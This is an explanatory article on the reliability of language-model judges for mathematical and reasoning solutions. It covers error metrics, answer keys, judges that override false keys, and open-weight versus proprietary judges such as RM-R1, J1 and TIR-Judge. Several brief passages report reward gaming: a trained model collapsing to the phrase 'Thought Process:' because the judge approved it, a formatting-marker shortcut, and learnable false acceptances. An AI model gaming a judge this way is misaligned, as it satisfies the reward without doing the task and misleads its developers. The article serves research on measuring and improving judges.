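# How reliably language models judge solutions, and how open and proprietary judges compare

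## What it means for a model to judge a solution, and how its errors are measured

A language model acts as a judge when someone gives it a problem and a proposed solution and asks whether the solution is right. Its verdict, which usually comes with a written explanation, might be "correct" or "incorrect", a mark out of seven, or a choice between two candidates. Researchers also call such a model a verifier, a critic or a generative reward model, depending mostly on how they plan to use the verdict.

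Models are used as judges mainly because human judgement is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for rating chatbots, and the argument is stronger for mathematics. Grading 200 solutions step by step for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of human work.

### Where the verdicts go

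The most familiar use of a judge is scoring benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which people compare models. A program can often mark short answers, but one that compares text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, so a judge often serves as backup. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a symbolic matcher marks the mathematics, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna is used only where the reference answer is a description that no matcher can handle. Proofs can't be marked by matching, so *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level lemmas, relies entirely on judges. When human experts reviewed proofs that these judges had accepted, they found 67% to 83% of them correct.

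A judge can also filter many attempts at the same problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers per problem, discarded those the judge rejected, and measured how many of the remaining answers were right. The system in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of candidate proofs, checks each one 64 times, and rewrites the best until one passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds have passed. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

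The remaining use is training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when a rule can confirm that its output is right, for example because the final answer equals a stored one or a program passes its tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe. Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm built on comparing a model's outputs for the same problem. In each round the model writes a group of outputs, and the rule gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the next update makes that output more or less likely. Suppose two of eight outputs are right. The average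 is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

No simple rule can confirm a proof written in ordinary language, so a judge has to check it. Shao and colleagues first trained a judge on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, then used its scores as the reward for a model that wrote proofs. Training of this kind reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and about 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

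### What the judge sees, and what it checks

In pairwise judging, the model reads two responses to the same problem and picks the better one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In single-solution judging, it reads one response and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and single-solution judging with uses such as grading students, where a mark has to be meaningful on its own. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, and that single marks can miss small differences and are likely to drift more when the judge model changes. A pairwise choice also doesn't establish correctness, because the judge may be picking the better of two wrong proofs.

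In step-level judging, the model gives a verdict on each step or identifies the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues test both, and they also derive a verdict on the whole solution, which fails if any step fails. Under this strict rule, the judge in *LemmaBench* tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that a human reader would have let pass. Some step-level judges are process reward models, which are trained specifically to score steps. Pandit and colleagues point out that these models measure whether a step could lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is true.

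A reference solution is a solution or answer that the judge may take as correct. When the judge has one, it can grade a short answer just by comparing the two. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to build such a grader for olympiad answers. It accepted 98.5% of the answers that humans marked right and rejected 99.6% of those they marked wrong. The official judging prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, forbids the judge to attempt the problem, as the copy in *Eigen-Agent* (2025) shows. Without a reference, the judge must work out for itself what is right. Being able to solve the problem is not always enough, because models give wrong verdicts on some of the problems they can solve. That share is the solve-to-judge gap.

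Those near-perfect figures apply only to checking final answers. The judging prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), a physics and astronomy benchmark, includes the instruction "You are not grading the derivation". Whether this limit matters depends on how often a right answer comes from wrong reasoning.

Suppose a problem asks for the area, in square metres, of a rectangular garden 3 metres wide and 6 metres long. The solver adds up the four sides, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6, and writes 18. That is the correct number, but the solver has computed the perimeter. For a garden of 4 by 6 metres, the same method would give 20 when the area is 24. A judge that checks only the answer accepts the solution, but a judge that checks the reasoning should reject it.

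*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes a real case that is just as crude, in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. How common this is depends on the problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of mathematics solutions by models of that time, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on the easiest subset and 51.8% on the hardest.

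Newer models still sometimes make reasoning errors in solutions with right answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors were harmless slips or side remarks, and only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of the two addressed whether a resonance frequency of a violin falls when a mute is put on the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued that the amplitude falls, which is not why the frequency does. Giving the judges the correct answer made them much better at spotting errors in solutions with wrong answers, but did not detectably help them with these 24.

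### Counting the errors

A judge can accept wrong work (false acceptance) or reject correct work (false rejection). These names are clearer than "false negative", which has no settled meaning in this field. Zhou and colleagues use it for rejecting a correct solution, while *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for accepting a flawed one.

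The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect work that it rejects. Two common summaries combine them, one as an arithmetic mean and the other as a harmonic mean:

Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Suppose a judge reads 100 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones. It accepts 95 of the correct proofs and rejects 30 of the wrong ones. Its TPR is 95% and its TNR is 30%, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. Its Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is 2 × 95 × 30 / 125, or 45.6%. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller rate, so accepting 70 wrong proofs keeps the score low despite the high TPR. A judge that accepts every proof has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a Balanced F1 of zero.

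The numbers are invented, but the profile is realistic. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a TPR of 95.2% and a TNR of 38.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on university-level proofs, which gives a Balanced F1 of 55.0%. Judges can also err toward rejecting solutions. In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, one DeepSeek model reported an error in 94.5% of all solutions. It caught 97.2% of the flawed ones but cleared only 7.8% of the sound ones. Of the eight judges tested, it ranked first on errors caught and last on balanced accuracy, at 52.5%.

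Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, works well enough for pairwise judging. When a judge grades single solutions, however, its accuracy depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions in the test. The table shows the same invented judge with only that mix changed.

| Proofs in the test | Plain accuracy | Accepted proofs that are correct | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
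|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct, 100 wrong | 62.5% | 57.6% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 45.6% |
| 100 correct, 900 wrong | 36.5% | 13.1% | 0.07 | 62.5% | 45.6% |
| 900 correct, 100 wrong | 88.5% | 92.4% | 0.28 | 62.5% | 45.6% |

In the middle row, where most proofs are wrong, a program that rejects every proof without reading it would score 90% on plain accuracy and easily beat the judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme case from safety testing, where 8.3% of the responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%, yet the second had the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it wrongly flagged fewer of the compliant responses, which were the large majority.

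The third column, usually called precision, matters to anyone who has to act on a verdict, but it depends on the test as well as the judge. *LemmaBench* reports precision of 67% to 83%. Ordinary F1 also depends on the test because it combines precision with TPR, which is why Pandit and colleagues gave Balanced F1 a separate name.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the first row, the judge agrees with the true labels 62.5% of the time. It accepts 82.5% of the proofs, and half of all the proofs are correct, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement and kappa is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. Collot and colleagues think kappa is the wrong measure here because it suits comparing two raters when the true labels are unknown and, like plain accuracy, it changes with the proportion of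 correct proofs.

They prefer balanced accuracy because it determines how much a judge shrinks the true difference between two models' scores on a benchmark. The difference is multiplied by Youden's J, which is the sum of TPR and TNR minus 1, or 0.25 for the invented judge. If one model proves 40% of the problems and another proves 20%, the invented judge would score them at 80% and 75%, reducing a gap of 20 points to 5.

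J also matters in training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of GRPO to show that training improves accuracy when J is positive and degrades it when J is negative. Their runs on Python problems, with artificial errors in the reward, also switched from improvement to degradation at J = 0. This result applies to random errors, but Gupta and Joshi found that false acceptances a model can learn to trigger can wreck training even when they are rare at the start, a risk that no single number for a judge measures.

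Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same solution. Naik and colleagues ask three times and count the share of proofs on which all three verdicts match. Because all three must match, a judge that gives its usual verdict nine times in ten on every proof would score only about 73%. Self-consistency does not measure accuracy, since a judge that accepts every proof would score 100%.

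### Open-weight and proprietary judges

Anyone can download the weights (the numbers produced by training) of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro or gpt-oss-120b. Many papers call such models open-source. A proprietary model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, is available only through its owner's service.

Open and proprietary judges differ first in cost, which matters because judging takes many calls. The proof search by Shao and colleagues checks each of its 64 initial proofs 64 times, producing 4,096 verdicts on one problem before any rewriting. Zhou and colleagues warn that defaulting to expensive proprietary judges can waste computation. In some of their settings, GPT-4o filtered answers no better than the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, though neither helped much.

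Others may be unable to repeat a measurement made with a hosted model, because its owner can change or withdraw it. A downloaded model stays as it is. Luong and colleagues list the date on which they queried each model, and *StudyBench* names a dated version of its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Readers can use these dates to identify the version that produced the scores, but a date doesn't let them run that version after its owner has retired it.

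Open weights also let users retrain the judge without the owner's permission. Kong and colleagues started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model that rejected only 38.7% of the wrong proofs on their benchmark. They trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted a proof only if all eight runs did. On held-out proofs, this judge reached an F1 of 82.1% and clearly beat GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Some of that gain may come from running the judge eight times, which users could also do with a proprietary model if they paid for the extra runs.

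## What an answer key does for a judge: the MT-Bench mathematics test and its successors

Early evidence that models misgrade problems they can solve came from ten mathematics questions in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 to compare chatbots. GPT-4 was much worse at grading the mathematics answers than at judging answers overall. Across the full set, when GPT-4 and a human rater both named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, slightly more often than two human raters did (81%).

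In one example, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295, and GPT-4 judged the second answer correct. In its explanation, GPT-4 gave the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it answered $280.

To measure how often GPT-4 failed by calling a wrong answer correct, the researchers had it compare answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to the ten MT-Bench mathematics questions. It read each pair in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, it failed 6 times. When the researchers had GPT-4 answer the question in a separate call and put that answer into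 the judging prompt as a reference, it failed 3 times.

So the "reference" was GPT-4's own work, and no human had checked it. GPT-4 solved the problem in both the second and third versions, but in the second its prompt also included two candidate answers, at least one of them often wrong. A language model produces each word based on all the text before it, so those answers could affect its solution. Zheng and colleagues found many cases in which GPT-4's working repeated a candidate's mistake exactly. In the third version, GPT-4 is given only the question in a separate call, so it can still make an error, but it can't copy one from the answers it is about to grade.

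Twenty verdicts on ten questions is very little data, so the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance, though the drop from 14 is harder to dismiss. The test also counted only false acceptances. A judge with a wrong key will mostly err by rejecting correct answers that don't match it, which this test could not detect. The judge was a model from early 2023, so its 70% failure rate is no guide to how often a current model misgrades simple arithmetic.

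### Keys written by people

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found 15 of the 40 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer drops a minus sign, so it gives the area as 0 instead of 3 and wrongly places the three points on a line.

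The researchers corrected these references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance, each of which took about an hour to write. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses, rejecting it if any part was wrong, and the researchers dropped about 13% of the responses, which got no clear verdict. Five of the models, the proprietary GPT-4o and four open-weight ones, then acted as judges. They graded single responses and also chose between two responses, one right and one wrong. Each judge worked with no key, with its own answer as the key, and with a human-written key.

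Since the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. On pairs from questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement with the analysts rose from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.78 when it used its own answer as the key. On questions it had answered wrongly, kappa was 0.28 with no key and 0.14 with its own answer as the key. That group is too small to establish that the wrong key did harm, but it plainly didn't help. With a human-written key, GPT-4o reached 0.80 on the same questions, close to the 0.86 it reached with such a key on questions it had answered correctly. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, showed almost the same pattern.

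A human-written key nearly closed the gap, so the judge's failure to solve the questions is the main cause. Those questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

The next table gives each judge's kappa over all the questions. Every model in it except GPT-4o is open-weight.

| Judge | Single responses, own key | Single responses, human key | Pairs, own key | Pairs, human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
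| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

*No Free Labels* is best known for claiming that a weak judge with a good key beats a strong judge that relies on its own answers. Its results support this for single responses, where Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, scored 0.63 with the human key and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers. For pairs, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 against Qwen's 0.56, though the margins of error overlap. When both had the human key, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B beat the proprietary GPT-4o on single responses and roughly tied with it on pairs.

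The key doesn't have to come from a person, as long as it is right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked about as well as human keys (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69, not a statistically significant difference). Editing the human keys to make them subtly wrong lowered kappa to 0.21, below the 0.46 that judges reached with no key. Keys taken from unrelated questions did not cause such a drop. With the subtly wrong keys, judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. The 2023 count left out wrongful rejections of this kind.

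This suggests that people could make keys with less work by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. But Krumdick and colleagues found that models acting as judges wrongly accept their own responses more often than other models' responses, and that using a judge's own answer as the key makes this bias worse.

One weakness of the study is that the analysts worked from the same human-written keys as the judges. An error in a key could mislead both, and their shared mistake would count as agreement.

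### Judges that overrule the key

A key is useful only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do by giving them false keys to factual questions. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The true key is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell. Each question came with two full-sentence answers, one matching each key. The judge had to grade against the key it received, so with the false key it should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". With false keys, a judge that went by the facts would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%.

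The questions came from four existing datasets, with about 1,000 from each of three and 452 from the fourth. Some false keys were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were believable mistakes written by GPT-5. Thirteen models acted as judges, three of them proprietary. The next table covers seven of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions on which false keys lowered accuracy the most. Each cell gives accuracy with true keys, then with false ones.

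| Judge | Weights | Random false keys | Plausible false keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | open | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | open | 98.3% → 58.3% | 97.3% → 86.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | open | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
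| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |

Llama-3.3-70B did worse than chance with random keys. GPT-4o's errors were more one-sided. It correctly rejected 85.5% of the answers that contradicted the random key but accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. In effect, GPT-4o accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the key and the facts the model had learned. The small thinking version of Qwen made the opposite error, accepting most answers that matched the key and most that were true in the real world.

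Lee and colleagues write that all their judges lose substantial accuracy, but in their own figures GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Proprietary judges weren't consistently more robust than open-weight ones, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did about as badly as the ordinary open models. The two most robust judges, GPT-5 and the larger thinking Qwen, both reason at length before answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller thinking Qwen still lost 40 points on SciQ. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest proprietary model in the test, so these results don't show how the judges of late 2026 behave.

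To find the cause, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced the key with the judge's wrong answer. Accuracy was then nearly the same as with the true key. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but they tended not to when the key conflicted with their own answers.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. With random keys on SciQ, GPT-4o normally lost 48.7 points, and telling it explicitly to grade by the key alone cut the loss to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used outside facts to argue against the key.

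Whether this is a fault depends on how the judge is used. Users need the judge to follow a key that has been updated, for example after a record is broken or an official is replaced, but would prefer it to flag a mistake in the key. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge identified the key as wrong and graded the response correctly.

However, judges seem poor at catching the mistakes that real keys contain. On the three datasets other than SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 3.5 points with plausible false keys, so it followed them almost as faithfully as true ones. A judge that resists the false key "Bing Russell" may well accept a key that gives the triangle's area as 0. Lee and colleagues tested only short factual questions, but their results are consistent with the harm that subtly wrong keys did in *No Free Labels*.

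### Whether a key can replace skill

For short answers, it is largely true that a judge needs a correct answer more than it needs skill at judging. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) gave reference answers to three models that were modest even then. On trivia questions, the open-weight Llama-3.1 70B reached a kappa of 0.93 with human graders when it marked GPT-3.5's answers. In the later Solve-to-Judge experiments, judges given the true answer scored about 95%. Krumdick and colleagues found that the human key improved every judge they tested, in both formats. Each improvement was larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B when both judged single responses with their own keys.

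Judges still differ in skill when they all have the same key. With human-written keys, kappa on pairs ranged from 0.50 for Yi 1.5 34B to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. Krumdick and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a program that picked whichever response was more similar to the key. The best of these programs, which compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning, reached 0.38. That is higher than the 0.17 that Yi and Qwen 2.5 7B scored with no key, but lower than the score of every judge that had one.

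The inference weakens further when an answer has many parts. *VADE* (2026) tested a judge on 60 answers to finance and law questions, giving it a reference analysis, the evidence and a list of items to check. Human reviewers with the same materials agreed with 96.7% of its rulings on single items but only 81.7% of its verdicts on whole answers. An answer had to pass every item, and there were more than ten items per answer on average, so small disagreements added up. The reviewers would have failed 6 of the 30 answers that the judge passed and passed 5 of the 30 that it failed.

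*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning, compared several judges using the same detailed marking scheme. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items. A majority agreed on 164 and the planners split two against two on the other 26, so some of the difficulty lay in the questions. The benchmark's regular judge agreed with the majority verdicts at a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5. The judges were therefore not interchangeable even with a shared marking scheme, although the builders had chosen the judging prompt for its agreement with the planners on this same sample, which may have favoured their regular judge.

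A key also provides little information about the reasoning behind an answer, as the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues suggested. Proofs present the same difficulty, because a valid proof may use a different argument from the reference. Two comparisons from 2026 measure how much a reference solution helps in judging proofs.

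## RM-R1: a judge told to solve reasoning questions before comparing answers

A judge without an answer key can try to work out the answer itself. In the 2023 MT-Bench test, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when its prompt told it to solve the problem first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built that instruction into the training of RM-R1, a family of open-weight judges that choose the better of two responses. The models came out in May 2025 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (7B, 14B and 32B).

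### From the prompt to the reward

Following its prompt, the judge first classifies the question as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning questions cover mathematics, coding and anything else that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat questions cover open-ended conversation, rewriting and safety. For a chat question, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria and compares the responses against it. For a reasoning question, it writes its own solution and then checks both responses against that solution.

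Both responses are already in the prompt while the judge solves the problem, so it can still copy their mistakes, as GPT-4 did.

An ordinary model can follow this prompt, but its judgements are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues therefore began with distillation, training a model to reproduce text that a stronger model wrote. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge just under 9,000 pairs. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions. For those pairs, they gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the correct verdict, then used the new reasoning it wrote to support that verdict as training examples.

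The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 64,000 more pairs. The judge writes seven judgements of each pair, and each one earns +1 if it names the better response and −1 if it doesn't.

The reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose the correct answer is 280, the judge's own solution gives 295, and the two responses say 280 and 115. If the judge picks 280 because it is closer to 295, it earns the same +1 as a judge that solved the problem correctly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that training on verdicts alone does not give a judge a reliable notion of whether code is correct. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that judges trained this way also still misjudge many questions they can solve.

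Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can also reinforce shortcuts. In roughly 30% of the main dataset that Chen and colleagues used, the rejected responses always contained a stray formatting marker and the accepted ones never did. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, so the researchers removed the pairs.

Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of judges from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from its reasoning model, R1. These judges skipped the distillation stage and were trained only with reinforcement learning. In the prompt they print for these judges, Chen and colleagues request only an evaluation and a verdict, with no instruction to sort questions or solve them.

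### Results against proprietary judges

The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench uses responses with subtle differences in content and tests whether style misleads the judge. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of everyday request. The last column gives accuracy on the mathematics part of RM-Bench.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average | RM-Bench mathematics |
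|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2% | 75.2% | 56.5% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 61.0% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 14B, from Qwen | 88.2% | 76.1% | 69.2% | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| RM-R1 7B, from DeepSeek | 80.1% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
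| RM-R1 14B, from DeepSeek | 88.9% | 81.5% | 68.5% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek | 90.9% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 81.5% | 91.8% |

On average, the 14B judges matched or beat GPT-4o and the 32B judges clearly beat it, though GPT-4o kept a small lead on RMB. But the three proprietary judges all dated from 2024, and none reasoned at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which wrote RM-R1's teaching examples, were not included in the comparison.

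In the last column, the judges trained without the solve-first instruction beat those trained with it on mathematics at every size, by 12 to 17 points. The starting models differ, so this doesn't show that the instruction does harm. But a judge can do very well on mathematics without it if the underlying model already reasons at length.

### Whether solving first made the difference

No experiment in *RM-R1* isolates the effect of telling the judge to solve the question first. The closest one compares judges that Chen and colleagues trained from the same 32B Qwen model and tested on RewardBench.

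| Training and prompt | Reasoning questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, criteria for every question | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, sorting and solve-first | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Distillation, then the same (the full RM-R1) | 95.2% | 91.4% |

The fourth row's prompt adds two instructions, to sort the questions and to solve the reasoning ones, so the 2.1-point gain over the third row reflects their combined effect. The gain is useful because it removes over a third of the remaining errors on reasoning questions, but reinforcement learning under a plain prompt had already supplied 8.1 of the 10 points gained by the fourth row.

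The last two rows differ only in the distillation stage, so its effect can be separated from that of the instruction. Distillation raised the overall score slightly but lowered the score on reasoning questions by 1.1 points. The overall gain came mainly from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.3%.

Chen and colleagues also compared RM-R1 with a version trained on the same data to output only the verdict. RM-R1 averaged 81.2% across the three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the verdict-only version. The two scored almost the same on RewardBench, and the largest difference was on RMB, which tests helpfulness and safety. Writing out reasoning evidently helped, but much of the gain had little to do with solving problems.

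The researchers trained and tested a 14B judge with output limits ranging from 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), using the same limit in training and testing. Accuracy rose with the limit. That judge started from a DeepSeek model, so its prompt didn't tell it to solve the problem first. A higher limit leaves more room to solve the problem and to reread the responses, so the result doesn't show which of these helped.

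### J1: judges that solve without an instruction

A judge may learn to solve the problem even if its training prompt doesn't tell it to. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that do this, with a prompt that doesn't mention solving the question. The prompt, reproduced on the team's conference poster, instructs the judge to reason and then score each response, without favouring a response for its position or length.

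In one published example, the problem is to find the total of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Before examining either response, the judge works out that each number appears in five subsets and that the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. It then accepts the response with the answer 105 and finds the addition error in the other.

The evidence for this behaviour is a few such transcripts, with no count of how often it happens. The training may not have produced it, since one of the starting models, Qwen3-32B, already reasoned at length. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a second prompt, which told an 8B judge to plan its evaluation and then carry out the plan. The judge averaged 62.1% over five benchmarks with this prompt, against 61.8% with the default. Neither prompt asked for a solution, but the result suggests that a prompt's wording matters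 less once a judge has been trained with reinforcement learning.

J1's training data consists of 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. For 5,000 competition mathematics problems, the rejected responses were a model's wrong answers. For 17,000 real requests to chatbots, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the rejected response was fluent but answered the wrong question. Because the researchers knew which response in each pair was better, they could reward correct verdicts even on requests with no single right answer.

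To reduce position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second, the researchers put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. The judge earned an extra reward only if it chose the better response in both orders. They also trained judges to score one response at a time, rewarding them when the better response got the higher score. Position bias cannot occur with only one response in the prompt, but two responses can get the same score.

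Their best judge, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, learned both formats. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses to questions with checkable answers, it chose the correct response 76.8% of the time. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 17% of pairs, and it was right in both orders on only 67.0%. When it scored the responses separately, it ranked 70.6% of pairs correctly and gave both responses the same score on 10.5%.

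The original Qwen3-32B scored 66.5% on the same benchmark, so training added about 10 points. The training method mattered as well as the data. EvalPlanner-Llama-70B, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different algorithm, scored 70.2%, while the J1 judge built on the 70B Llama model scored 72.9%.

The J1 paper also compares its judge with o3, which *RM-R1* does not. Over five benchmarks, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask averaged 80.8%, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 78.4% and o3 77.4%. J1 beat o3 on three of the five, but o3 led by 75.7% to 71.4% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning pairs. Most of J1's performance came from its starting model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged 77.3% before any training as a judge. The comparison slightly favours J1 because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench, one of the five benchmarks, to choose the final version of their model.

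### Letting the judge compute

A judge that solves a problem in words can still make arithmetic errors. TIR-Judge (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*) can write and run Python code and read the output before giving a verdict. In one example, a letter had to be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, found that the second was not all in capitals, and chose the first. The plain Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 by reading, then chose the second on the grounds that it had more.

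Xu and colleagues trained 4B and 8B judges on about 26,000 pairs. A correct verdict earned full reward only if the judge's code ran without errors, the judge ran code at most three times, and the output followed the required format. For safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge also had to avoid using Python. A correct verdict that failed any of these conditions earned a tenth of the full reward.

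Python was of little use to Qwen3-8B without this training. On PPE Correctness, the model chose correctly 65.5% of the time without Python and 65.7% with it. When it scored responses one at a time, Python lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. After training, the best 8B judge reached 75.7% on pairs. The proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Xu and colleagues had not trained to judge, scored 74.8% without Python and 78.0% with it.

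The gains were largest on tasks where a short program can check the answer. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 80.8% on instructions with checkable requirements, from 80.2% to 94.0% on mathematics and from 57.8% to 68.8% on short programs. On graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 57.3% to 58.5%. These figures combine the effects of Python and training. Judges trained the same way without Python did worse on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly better on chat and safety, so Python accounts for part of the gain.

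The judge that scored 75.7% learned without a teacher model, by alternating reinforcement learning with training on its own successful transcripts. A version that started from Gemini 2.5 Flash's transcripts scored 73.0%. So a judge can acquire this skill without distillation, although the full RM-R1 recipe relies on it.

### Whether better judges make better rewards

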